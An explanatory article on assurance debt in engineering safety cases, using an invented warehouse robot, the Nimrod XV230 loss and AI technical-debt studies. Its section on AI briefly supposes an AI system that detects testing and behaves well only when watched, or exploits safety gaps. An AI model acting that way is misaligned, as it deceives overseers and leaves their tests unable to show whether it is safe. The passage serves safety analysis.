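# Assurance debt in safety cases during early development

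## Safety cases and the meaning of assurance debt

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants, oil and gas installations, medical devices and military equipment, often because a regulator or customer has to decide whether to accept the system. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, starts from the wording of a 2007 UK defence standard, which requires "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe. The same kind of argument about security or availability is called an assurance case.

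A project can do the work behind a safety case while it designs the system, or leave that work until after the system is built. Assurance debt is, roughly, the part of the work that a project has put off and will still have to do. The term is based on "technical debt", a metaphor software engineers have used since 1992.

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines three terms that recur in discussions of safety cases. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system under stated conditions. Evidence is anything objective offered in support of a claim, such as a test report or an operating log. An argument is a set of premises with a conclusion, and that conclusion can serve as a premise of another argument.

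### The warehouse robot

In an invented example, a company is building a wheeled robot that carries loads around a warehouse where people also walk, and the robot must stop before it touches a person. The single claim at the top of its safety case is that the robot is acceptably safe to carry loads of up to 200 kilograms among trained staff in this warehouse, including the loading dock. Each qualification limits what the company has to show. A claim that covered untrained visitors would need more support.

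The level below the top claim lists the hazards, which are states of the robot and its surroundings that could lead to harm. Each hazard has its own claim that the design keeps it under control, and the evidence for each claim is listed below it.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person is in the robot's path and the scanner has not picked them up | The scanner detects a person at 4 metres or more | Detection trials with people standing, crouching and carrying boxes |
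| The scanner has detected a person, but the robot cannot stop in time | From top speed, with a full load, the robot stops before the 4-metre gap closes, even if the person is walking towards it | Braking trials |
| The robot has stopped, and moves off while the person is still close | The robot stays still until its path is clear | Analysis of the control software; tests with deliberately faulty sensor signals |

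Suppose the robot's top speed is 1.5 metres per second, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage, and braking trials on dry concrete give a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared. The robot rolls 0.3 metres before braking starts and another 0.75 metres while it brakes (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). In the 1.2 seconds it takes to stop, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.9 metres. Together they cover about 3 of the 4 metres, so on dry concrete the claim holds with about a metre to spare.

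None of this is proof. Hawkins and colleagues point out that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper one is probably true. The step up to the top claim also assumes that the list of hazards is complete, but this list omits the hazard of a load sliding off when the robot brakes hard.

Engineers usually draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, where rectangles hold claims ("goals") and arrows lead down from them to circles that hold the evidence ("solutions"). Other shapes hold the strategy for splitting a claim, the context and the assumptions. A small hollow diamond marks an undeveloped goal, which somebody must still break down and support. SCSC calls claims that do not yet have evidence "aspirational" and accepts them as a normal part of a growing case, since they can show that there is a plan to support them. It warns that without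 critical review they become self-fulfilling prophecies, with later tests designed to confirm the claims.

### From technical debt to AI safety debt

The debt comparison comes from *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), a short report on a program for managing portfolios of cash securities. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt", and favoured a little debt because it speeds development, provided that the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. The interest is the time spent on code that is not quite right, and an organisation that never repays can come to a standstill. Cunningham compared the older practice of working out a whole program before writing any of it to paying "up-front and in-full", and preferred to grow the product in steps.

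Software engineers later applied the term to so many kinds of problems that researchers tried to narrow its meaning. In *Reframing Technical Debt*, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025) keep a definition agreed at an earlier seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. Technical debt consists of design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but make later changes more costly or impossible. Its impact "is limited to internal system qualities, primarily maintainability and evolvability". They caution against overusing the term and would not apply it to a problem that incurs no interest. On this definition, the risk that the robot hits somebody is not technical debt, because an injury is not an internal quality of the robot.

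In *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (2018), Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser introduced "safety debt", which they class as a form of technical debt. It consists of the safety obligations a team leaves unfulfilled because it has given priority to a working release. Their team at the University of Notre Dame was building Dronology, software that controls several small drones at once in emergencies such as river rescues. Early versions could already fly many drones together, but collision avoidance that the team could trust was taking several rounds of prototyping. The team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes so that field tests could continue, and the missing collision avoidance was its safety debt. Tracking this debt is part of SafetyScrum, their adaptation of a common method for developing software in short cycles.

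The Dronology team mainly owed a safety feature. But even with all the safety features in place, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser do not call a release safe until someone has sufficiently inspected and evaluated them, which is close to a debt of evidence.

*Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt* (Wallich and Douglas, 2026) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems. It defines AI safety debt as the cost of closing the gaps that have built up between a system's safety approach and the one it needs. A safety technique that works on today's model but will not scale to a stronger, less transparent one adds to the debt. Wallich and Douglas propose recording the gaps on "debt cards". They argue that this debt is harder to manage than technical debt because capabilities and contexts of use shift unpredictably, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, the harm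 falls largely on third parties, and adversaries or the AI systems themselves may exploit a gap.

The number of debt terms is still growing. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and identifies 31 types of AI technical debt, which it links to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns. One of its seven classes, "Testing & Quality Assurance Debts", covers shortcomings in how a team tests its product. This differs from assurance debt, despite the similar name, because a team can test thoroughly and still have no argument that connects the tests to a claim about safety.

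### Assurance debt and assurance deficits

"Assurance debt" has no standard definition. SCSC does not include it among the assurance terms it defines, and none of the works on related kinds of debt defines it. A workable definition is the claims and evidence that a project will need but has not yet stated or gathered, together with the added cost of delaying them. For example, the robot may already have excellent brakes, but if nobody has measured them, the company still has to run the trials even though it has nothing left to build.

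The older term "assurance deficit" partly overlaps with assurance debt. Hawkins and colleagues use it for any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence in a safety argument. Such a gap can arise from an ordinary mistake, such as testing a different version of the system from the one in the argument. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), a paper on the assurance of software-controlled machines, applies the term more broadly, to deficits in the claims, the rules of inference and the evidence.

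The robot's safety case has an assurance deficit at the loading dock. All the braking trials took place on dry concrete, but the dock floor gets wet when it rains. If the robot decelerated at only 0.5 metres per second squared there, it would need 3.2 seconds to stop, and the robot and walker together would need nearly 7.7 metres when only 4 are available. Nobody knows whether deceleration on the wet floor is that low. Hawkins and colleagues call such places "blind spots", where the missing evidence may turn out to support the claim or count against it.

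An assurance deficit becomes debt when someone has to close it later, and many never do. Because a team could go on producing evidence indefinitely, Hawkins and colleagues want the effort spent on a deficit to reflect its risk. They would let a deficit stand if contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or if the doubt, were it justified, would weaken the rest of the argument only slightly. In their example of an insulin pump, a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. Tests on the finished pump would reveal the error, so nobody has to audit the word processor, and the deficit can stay open for the life of the product without becoming debt.

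The top claim includes the dock, so the company cannot honestly make that claim until it knows how the robot brakes on the wet floor there. Instead of running the trials, it could keep the robots out of the dock and narrow the claim to match, which would eliminate the debt. Limiting the conditions of use is one of four remedies for a deficit that Hawkins and colleagues list, along with redesigning the system, adding to the safety argument and gathering further evidence for confidence in it.

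Assurance debt also includes claims that nobody has written down. The sliding load appears in the robot's safety case, at most, as a general doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete. The company still needs to add a claim about it, with some evidence, before the case is sound.

### Principal, interest and exposure

The principal of an assurance debt is the work needed to close a gap when it opens. For the wet floor, suppose this is two days of trials with a hose, while the prototype, the instruments and the engineers who ran the dry trials are still in the test hall.

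Interest is the growth of that cost over time. Six months later the robot has new wheels and a heavier battery, the instruments have gone back to the hire firm, and the engineer who designed the trials has left. The work now takes two weeks, because the team must repeat the dry trials as well. If the robot fails, the company must refit fifty finished machines instead of one prototype. This differs slightly from interest on technical debt, which Avgeriou and colleagues describe as the extra cost of working with a flawed design, in the form of slower progress, new defects and lost quality. Interest on assurance debt is mostly a rise in the cost of getting the evidence or of acting on what it shows. There is no interest if the robot does not change and the hall stays free, because the trials then cost the same in September as in March.

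Exposure is the risk of harm while the gap stays open, and it need not move with the interest. While the robot runs in a fenced hall with nobody inside, its unknown braking performance on wet concrete endangers no one, though the interest may rise every week. Once the same robot is working in the dock and its design is frozen, the interest may stop while the exposure is at its highest. Technical debt has no counterpart to exposure. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) says that technical debt is a problem only if a team plans to change the affected system or component. That rule is sensible for untidy code but would be reckless for a robot whose design is frozen.

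A project can also reduce its exposure without reducing the principal. Dronology did this by banning overlapping routes, so the drones needed collision avoidance less often, though the team still had none it could trust. A speed limit in the dock would do the same for the robot. At 0.5 metres per second, the gap between robot and walker would shrink by only about 2.3 metres before the robot stopped, even using the pessimistic figure for wet concrete. That figure is still a guess, and the limit helps only while it is in force.

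### Where the comparison with money fails

Unlike a borrower, a project may not know how much assurance debt it has, or that it has any. In Dronology, the feature that hands control of a drone back to a human operator had passed its tests and worked on numerous flights. Then a new operator took over with the throttle fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The hazard had been present on the earlier flights, but nobody had listed it. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser afterwards added a claim about it to the safety case, with operator training as a stopgap until they found a better solution.

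The size of even a known debt can be hard to estimate. Eric Allman's *Managing Technical Debt* describes how the University of California, Berkeley, chose not to spend a million dollars upgrading an email system that it planned to replace within 12 months. In November 2011, two disks failed in quick succession during unusually heavy use, and the system went down. The official responsible had known about the capacity shortage and taken the risk. The size of an AI safety debt may be impossible to estimate if closing the gap depends on an unsolved scientific problem.

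The people who take on assurance debt may also not be the ones who bear its consequences. Allman observes that developers can usually pass the burden of technical debt to others, including the colleagues who maintain the code and the customers who use it, and that this encourages them to take on more. A safety gap can injure somebody who had no part in the decision. This is unfair, and it also distorts the calculation of whether to repay the debt. Allman sees no point in repaying a technical debt if the interest will come to less than the repayment. A company that applied this rule to the wet floor would weigh two days of trials against its own later costs, and would count a broken leg in the loading dock only to the extent that it had to pay for it.

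## How assurance debt builds up during development

Most assurance debt comes from ordinary decisions about what to write down, measure and build next. Few projects decide outright to put off their safety work, and the people making those ordinary decisions may not notice that they are taking on debt. The debt builds up in several ways, all of which can easily occur in one project.

### Leaving the safety case to the end

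An organisation that sees the safety case as a document for the regulator has little reason to start it before the regulator asks. In *Safety Case Development*, Wilson, Kelly and McDermid drew on experience of the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries and found that teams often treated the safety case as something to present after construction. By then, much of the engineers' judgement has gone unrecorded. Whoever writes the case has to work out the designers' reasons from drawings and test reports, and some of the designers may have left.

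*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) calls this "after-the-fact assurance", one of three problems with safety cases that it attributes to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A safety case that starts when development is complete comes too late to influence the design. It also makes confirmation bias more likely, because a company that has already paid for a system is under pressure to show that it is safe, and its engineers may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The third problem is that writing the case can become a paperwork exercise.

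### The Nimrod safety case

All three problems appeared in the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. The danger had grown in three steps. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, the manufacturer's successor connected more equipment to it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment was added in about 1989. No regulation required a safety case for a military aircraft until September 2002, when the Nimrod had been in service for almost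 33 years.

Work on the Nimrod's safety case had started a little before that, in April 2001. It took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry figures quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the company then responsible for the design, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the duct fire, hazard H73, had both labels. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The Ministry of Defence's project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the BAE Systems reports.

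This reflected a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The assumption persisted even after a duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. BAE Systems had at least listed H73, so this part of the debt was on record, but the people approving the work did not read the record.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described many safety cases for old military equipment as "elaborate archaeological exercises" in design papers from decades earlier. They covered the equipment as designed and did not account for its age. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped with the aircraft's safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed. Haddon-Cave agreed with McDermid and Kelly that reconstructing the safety case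 that engineers should have written during development is counterproductive. For an old system, they would look at the hazards that arise in operation and ask which controls are inadequate. On this view, a project that waits long enough can no longer clear its original assurance debt and has to assess the system in operation instead.

The Nimrod accident is weaker evidence against late safety cases than it may seem. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case, written in those same years, would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The delay made the work harder, and 30 years of apparently safe flying encouraged complacency, but the immediate failure was poor work on the safety case. The Nimrod is also only one accident. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects that Leveson gives it too much space and does not show that safety cases fail in general. Wilson and colleagues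 thought that most of the safety cases they knew were sound, and that poor practice mainly made them expensive to produce and maintain.

### Claims that nobody writes down

A team is least likely to write down a claim that all its members already believe. Wilson and colleagues observed that a safety case often depends on a few key people who know the assumptions behind the design that the document omits.

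Their paper mentions a control system with two channels, either of which can do the job alone. The design is safe enough only if the channels fail independently. If each channel fails once in 1,000 flights and the failures are independent, both fail on about one flight in a million. But if one in every hundred channel failures has a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a common power supply, the rate rises to about 11 in a million. An engineer who later puts both channels on one power supply to save weight will see no objection unless somebody has written down that they must stay independent.

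The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) therefore tells British nuclear inspectors to expect the safety case for each stage of a plant's life to identify the key assumptions that later stages inherit.

With an AI model, the missing claim may be about what counts as good performance. Tukur and colleagues describe a team that trains a healthcare model for accuracy, then has to retrain it after learning that the priority was to avoid missing sick patients. A highly accurate model can still miss them. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that declares everybody healthy is 99% accurate and misses every case.

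### Tests that leave no usable evidence

Engineers run many tests to answer an immediate question, such as which of two brake pads to buy, and a glance at the results may be enough for that. A safety case needs a record of which robot was tested, with what software and load, on what floor and at what speed. Without those details, nobody can show that the tested system is the one the claim describes.

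Suppose, with invented figures, that the warehouse company has planned braking trials to choose its brake pads. Recording the stopping distance and details of each run would take 10 days of work. The team skips the records, chooses a pad and takes the test rig apart. When the team later needs the stopping distances for the safety case, recording them takes 15 days because it must first rebuild the rig.

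The principal is 10 days and the interest is 5. The company incurs all the interest on the day the rig comes down. Before then, it could have put the work off without adding to it, as long as the trials were still going on. The figures only illustrate the mechanism and should not be used to estimate how much work delay adds on real projects.

Calculations can become unusable in the same way. Wilson and colleagues found that safety analyses often left out the formulae or the assumptions, including shortcuts that work only for small probabilities. Suppose a machine stops when any one of its ten parts fails, and each part has a 0.1% chance of failing. An engineer can add the chances to get 1%, which is almost exactly right. If new data put each chance at 10%, the same method gives 100%, but the true figure for independent failures is about 65%. Someone who has only the original 1% cannot tell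 whether the method still applies.

In machine learning, the missing details are often settings. Tukur and colleagues give the example of a team that cannot reproduce a model's accuracy because nobody logged the random seeds, batch sizes or learning schedules from earlier experiments. The original result may have been correct, but a reviewer cannot check it.

### Design choices that make safety harder to show

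A project can also take on assurance debt without skipping any tests or records, by choosing a design whose safety takes a lot of work to demonstrate. One claim in the robot's safety case is that the robot stays still until its path is clear. The company could build a small, separate controller that reads the scanner and cuts power to the motors. The analysis would then concentrate on that controller, the scanner and the power switch. Or the company could put the stopping rule inside the navigation software, which already receives the scanner data. This is quicker to build, and the robot may behave identically in every test. But a fault anywhere in the navigation software might then set the robot moving, so the analysis has to cover all of that software and be repeated after many of the updates.

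The company can still switch to a separate controller, but switching costs more once it has ordered the circuit boards. For similar reasons, the Office for Nuclear Regulation wants work on some subjects, such as human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), to progress early enough to influence a design. Long before a detailed analysis is feasible, it also expects an outline of how the owner will eventually dismantle a plant.

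AI developers face the same choice when they decide how closely to connect their models. In an example from Tukur and colleagues, several models take their inputs from one large script, and a change to any part of the script means revisiting every model that depends on it. If each of those models has its own safety claims, one small edit can mean repeating many tests.

### Changes that overtake the evidence

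Evidence becomes stale when it no longer supports its claim because the system, its use or an assumption has changed. A stale test report may still be an accurate record of the test.

Suppose a software update raises the robot's top speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second because customers want faster deliveries. The brakes are unchanged and still slow it at 1.5 metres per second squared. The robot now travels about 1.7 metres before it stops, which takes about 1.5 seconds, and in that time a person walking towards it covers nearly 2.5 metres. Together they cover about 4.2 metres, but the scanner is only guaranteed to detect the person within 4 metres. The braking claim is now false, and a programmer who changed one number in a settings file might never think to check it.

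Wilson and colleagues warn that without a clear structure, it is very difficult to tell which parts of a safety case a change affects. Engineers have methods for detecting stale evidence, but these methods depend on someone having already linked the evidence to its claims.

A change of use can have the same effect. The RAF used its Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, while the ministry kept postponing their retirement. Haddon-Cave counts both among the steps that led to the accident. For an AI system, the change may be in data that someone else controls. Tukur and colleagues describe a bank that renames fields in its transaction records and adds new categories without tracking the changes. Its fraud detector misreads the new records and produces a surge of false alarms.

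### Small gaps in different teams

Several teams may each leave a gap that looks harmless from where they sit. On dry concrete, the robot's braking claim held with about a metre to spare. Suppose that three teams each postpone a question because a metre seems plenty, and that the answers, in invented figures, would have been these:

| Team | Question it postponed | Answer | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
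| Scanner | How well does the scanner detect people in dark clothing? | From 3.7 metres, not 4 | 0.3 metres |
| Software | How long does the program take to confirm a detection? | An extra 0.2 seconds | 0.6 metres |
| Brakes | How do worn pads perform? | Deceleration falls from 1.5 to 1.3 metres per second squared | 0.4 metres |

Any one of these gaps would leave the claim true. Together they use up about 1.3 metres, and the robot hits the person. Each team judged its own gap reasonably, but all three were relying on the same spare metre. The debt belongs to the stopping claim as a whole, and no single team is likely to have listed it.

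Wilson and colleagues reported "surprising inconsistencies" between the separate analyses in real safety cases. Engineers tended to connect these analyses ad hoc. In AI projects, the people who prepare the data, train the model and run the finished service often work separately. Tukur and colleagues found social or cultural debt of this kind in 10 of the studies they reviewed. In their example, a machine-learning team changes the format of a model's input without telling the data engineers, whose software keeps supplying the old format.

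### How often researchers report these debts in AI

The July 2026 review that supplied these AI examples also counts how often each type of debt appears in the research literature. Tukur and colleagues searched four databases for peer-reviewed work on technical debt in AI systems published since 2015, and retrieved 1,351 records. They removed 115 duplicates and screened out 997 papers that were irrelevant or had no accessible full text. They read the remaining 239 in full, and 60 met their criteria. Two of the researchers independently labelled the problems in those 60 studies, and the team grouped the 101 initial labels into the 31 types of debt.

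| Type of debt | Studies reporting it, out of 60 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test debt | 17 (28%) | Adequate tests of the code, the data or the model's behaviour |
| Documentation debt | 15 (25%) | Records of data assumptions, evaluation methods and design decisions |
| Requirement debt | 14 (23%) | A clear statement of what the system must do |

The most common type overall was data debt, meaning poor or untracked data, which appeared in 27 studies.

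These are percentages of studies, so they do not show that 28% of AI projects test too little. The counts also overlap, with ten studies reporting all three types in the table and 23 reporting at least one. Researchers cataloguing technical debt tend to find familiar types, and a type may be rare in the literature because few people have looked for it. The search terms included "technical debt", "anti-patterns" and "smell" (programmers' slang for a sign of bad design) but nothing about safety cases. The review is good evidence that AI developers take on the components of assurance debt, but it cannot show how often they lack a safety argument.

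### Why the debt is harder to manage in AI

Wallich and Douglas argue for their four reasons in *Position* but do not measure how much difference each one makes.

First, an AI model's capabilities and contexts of use change unpredictably. The model may gain an ability in training that its developers did not plan, or users may find a purpose for it that the developers never considered. The evidence in its safety case can then become outdated without anyone having made a change that would prompt a review, whereas the robot gets faster only when somebody decides to make it faster.

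The second reason is that closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem. The warehouse company can postpone its braking trials knowing that they will take 10 days now or 15 later. But if a developer's safety claim depends on how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring, there may be no accepted way to find out.

Wallich and Douglas also point out that the harm falls largely on third parties. Other dangerous technology can also harm people who had no part in its safety case, as it did the crew of XV230. AI differs more in its reach. A warehouse manager knows who walks near the robot and can keep them away from it, but the developer of a widely used model cannot do the same for everyone its output affects.

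Finally, adversaries and AI systems may exploit a gap. Rain falls on the loading dock whether or not the company has tested the brakes there, so the company can estimate its exposure from the weather. An attacker, however, looks for untested conditions, and a failure that occurs once in a million random trials may happen every day once someone has found out how to cause it. An AI system that could tell when it was being tested, and behaved well only then, would create the same difficulty without any attacker, and more tests of the same kind would not reduce the debt.

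## The view that the safety argument should start first

Many safety engineers think that a project should begin its safety case before it has a design, and should use the safety case's claims to decide what to build and test. A team that works this way writes down its assumptions as it makes them, and knows before each trial which measurements the safety case will need. The first version serves as a plan that the engineers revise as they learn more, and nobody expects it to be complete or even correct.

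### What an early argument can change

Hobbs, Joyce and Diemert (2024), in *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case*, complain that engineers often treat the safety case as the "wrapping up" of the safety process and begin it only after the hazard and risk analysis. Building a good safety case takes a lot of critical thinking, which does little for the product if it comes that late. In their own work in the automotive, aerospace, energy, nuclear and rail industries, they used a safety case that grew with the system to shape the safety concept (the outline of how a system will prevent or survive failures), derive safety requirements, influence the architecture, and concentrate testing where it was most likely to yield useful results.

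For example, an engineer who has to support the claim that the warehouse robot stays still until its path is clear will ask which parts could start the motors. If the engineer asks this before the company orders circuit boards, the company can still cheaply choose the separate controller, whose safety is easier to show.

Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, lists what tends to go wrong when the safety case is left until last. A team may find that it cannot make a satisfactory safety argument for its design, and in extreme cases companies have discarded finished products and redeveloped them. A team that keeps its design may have to settle for a weaker argument. For example, a fence between people and a machine supports a simple claim that anyone can check by looking. Without the fence, the team may have to argue that a particular sequence of failures is improbable,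 using failure rates that a reviewer can dispute.

Kelly's example is the Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. The designers worked more or less independently of the safety case and handed a firm proposal to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that it could not write a convincing case. The designers then did an expensive redesign, again leaving the safety case until afterwards, and the safety department found other serious problems. Only the third redesign, which included the safety case in the design requirements, was acceptable. This is good evidence that late safety work can lead to expensive redesigns, but it comes from one plant, and by the third redesign the designers had also learned from the earlier failures. Kelly says that few practitioners will publicise such experiences, which makes it hard to tell how common they are.

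### Finding hazards before there is a design

An early safety case needs identified hazards to address, so Kelly puts several tasks before its first version. The team writes a safety plan that assigns roles and procedures, and lists the safety properties that standards and the customer require. It then looks for hazards in the outline design and estimates the risk from each, based on the severity and likelihood of harm. It uses these estimates to work out targets, such as the highest tolerable failure rate for each category of risk.

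For software, Kelly suggests looking for hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Reviewers take a diagram of the main processes and the data passing between them, and ask what would happen if each flow of data deviated from the design. In the robot, the scanner sends a message to the motor controller when it detects a person. If the message never arrives, the robot does not stop. If it arrives late, the robot stops too close to the person. If it arrives when nobody is there, the robot brakes hard and the load may slide off. The sliding load was missing from the robot's original hazard list, and reviewers could have found it from a sketch.

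Reviewers also have to consider the system's surroundings. Kelly's lecture *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* analyses the Lufthansa Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in September 1993. By its approximate figures, the aircraft was 750 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, moving at 170 knots without braking, and braking began 12 seconds and 950 metres later. The hazard was an aircraft moving at that speed without braking. Standing water, a tail wind and an earth wall helped turn it into an accident. Likewise, a hazard analysis for the robot would be incomplete if it ignored the wet floor of the loading dock.

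### From the top claim to the evidence

Hawkins summarises the six steps of Kelly's standard method for building a safety argument. The warehouse company can follow most of them while it still has only a sketch of the robot, a target load and speed, and a scanner listed in a catalogue.

Step 1 is to state the claim: the robot is acceptably safe to carry loads of up to 200 kilograms among trained staff in this warehouse, including the loading dock. In step 2 the team pins down the terms, such as which version of the design it means by "the robot", what rate of injury it would accept, and what training the staff have had. Step 3 is to choose a strategy for supporting the claim, which in this case is to deal with each hazard in turn. Step 4 is to record what the strategy relies on, including the list of hazards and the assumption that it is complete. In step 5 the team carries out the strategy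 by writing new claims:

1. The robot detects anyone in its path at 4 metres or more.
2. When it detects someone at that distance, it stops before touching them.
3. Once it has stopped, it stays still until its path is clear.
4. The load stays in place under the hardest braking.
5. If the scanner fails, or its link to the motor controller does, the robot stops.

The team repeats the cycle from step 1 for each new claim until it reaches claims that evidence can support directly. Step 6 is to cite that evidence. At the concept stage there is almost none, so the team describes the trial or analysis it plans to carry out.

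Hawkins and Kelly had earlier added a check in which the team asks, at every step, how assurance could be lost. The robot's first claim might be too vague for any test to contradict. The context might describe an older version of the design. All five lower claims might be true and the top one still false, perhaps because the robot can trap somebody's foot while turning on the spot. For each deficit, the team decides whether to fix it or record why it is tolerable. The check takes little work at this stage because at most a diagram has to change.

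### Three versions of the safety case

Kelly recommends that the team issue the safety case several times as the system develops. The scheme comes from a British defence standard for software, which specifies three versions.

| Version | When the team issues it | What the argument contains |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | After defining and reviewing the system requirements | Main safety objectives, the approach to arguing for them, and the kinds of evidence expected |
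| Interim | After the initial design and the first validation work | The same argument, revised to fit the detailed design |
| Operational | Just before the system enters service | The full argument, with complete evidence from the system as built and tested |

Other industries set the stages differently. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had one safety case before fuel was first loaded, another before it first generated power, and another before it could supply the national grid.

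The preliminary version must be written without a detailed design. Kelly illustrates it with a new braking system for cars. The outline argument has three branches. The first addresses hazards, and separates those known from older brakes from the new ones because the two groups will need different evidence. The second covers compliance with the law, safety standards and best practice. The third argues, feature by feature, that the new system is safer than existing ones. Drawing the argument also shows the team what it still has to define, such as "normal operation" and which existing brakes it will use for the comparison.

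One purpose of the preliminary case is to show the regulator or customer this outline and get at least informal agreement that the approach would be convincing. For the robot, the company would ask the warehouse operator's safety officer before the trials whether 20 braking runs on each type of floor would be enough. If the officer wants 50, the company can plan for 50 while it still has the test hall.

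### Challenging each level of the argument

A team could follow the six steps and issue all three versions without ever seriously asking whether its argument is wrong. Hawkins adds a check after each level of the argument. Before breaking a claim down further, the developers look for significant challenges to what they have just written, decide how to answer each one, and make the changes. Hawkins wants the developers to do this themselves because a team that leaves all criticism to a later reviewer has little reason to think about how its argument could fail.

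The worked example is an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the level below has one claim for each hazard in the hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Hawkins finds five challenges to even this small argument, and together they require every kind of answer the method offers.

One challenge to the pump's safety argument is that a user might modify the pump. The engineers can rebut this with tests before release that show the pump is tamper-proof. Another challenge is that the design document might not match the pump as manufactured, so they write a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the document, such as its writers' experience and the way colleagues reviewed it. Users might also not follow the guide. The engineers answer this with an operational argument about training and audits, whose evidence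 will not exist until the pumps are in use. The hazard log might be incomplete, so they defend the process by which they compiled it and set up monitoring through which users can report new hazards. The last challenge has evidence behind it, because materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions that the log does not mention. The engineers respond by adding the hazard to the log and a fourth claim to the argument. If they learn of the reactions before choosing a plastic, they can choose one that the earlier pumps did not use.

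Hawkins keeps the confidence arguments apart from the main argument about risk, so that a reader can see why the pump is safe without also reading about its designers' qualifications. The developers also keep a separate view that records the challenges they have answered. People outside the team then review the safety case, often at project milestones, and look for challenges the developers missed. After release, the owner keeps watching for contrary evidence and reviews the safety case whenever the pump or its use changes.

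### Eliminative argumentation

Hawkins's method uses challenges to test a mainly positive argument. Eliminative argumentation goes further by building the argument from the doubts themselves. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, proposed the underlying principle as a way to judge how much confidence a safety case deserves. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, trace the principle to Francis Bacon, who suggested in 1620 that investigators could establish a theory by refuting all the reasons it might be false. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, ten successful braking trials add confidence only to the extent that they remove a reason to think the robot would fail to stop.

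Such a reason is a defeater, and there are three types. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, give an example of each:

- A rebutting defeater attacks a claim. The valve will open, unless it is stuck.
- An undermining defeater attacks a piece of evidence. All the tests passed, but the tested system is not the one in use.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from one to the other. If the team has resolved every doubt on its list then the claim is true, unless there is a doubt that nobody listed.

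Goodenough counts a hazard as a rebutting defeater because its presence would contradict a claim that the system is safe. Engineers who look for hazards are already looking for defeaters. Eliminative argumentation extends their search to the evidence and reasoning about the system.

The notation also shows which doubts are still open. Diemert and colleagues demonstrate this with an argument that it will snow in Vancouver tomorrow. One doubt is that the air may not hold enough moisture. A storm over the Pacific is evidence against this, but the wind could change or the storm could miss the city. The forecaster has evidence against both possibilities, but some doubt about that evidence remains. The mark "Res", for residual, shows that the author has accepted this doubt. Another doubt is that the temperature may not fall far enough. The evidence against this is good and gets the mark "OK". The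 marks that matter most during development are "UNA", for evidence that is not yet available, and "UND", for a part of the argument that nobody has developed.

The "UNA" and "UND" marks show outstanding assurance debt. A "Res" mark shows an assurance deficit that the team has decided to accept, so it is not debt unless somebody later reverses that decision. Without such marks, debt and accepted deficits look much the same on a diagram.

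Diemert and colleagues use the marks to plan how confidence should rise as evidence arrives, an approach they call incremental assurance. For each doubt, the team writes down in advance how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify. In one of their examples, the doubt is that a list-sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together justify moderate confidence that it has none. A formal proof would justify high confidence but is not yet available, so the team records in the argument both the moderate confidence and what would raise it.

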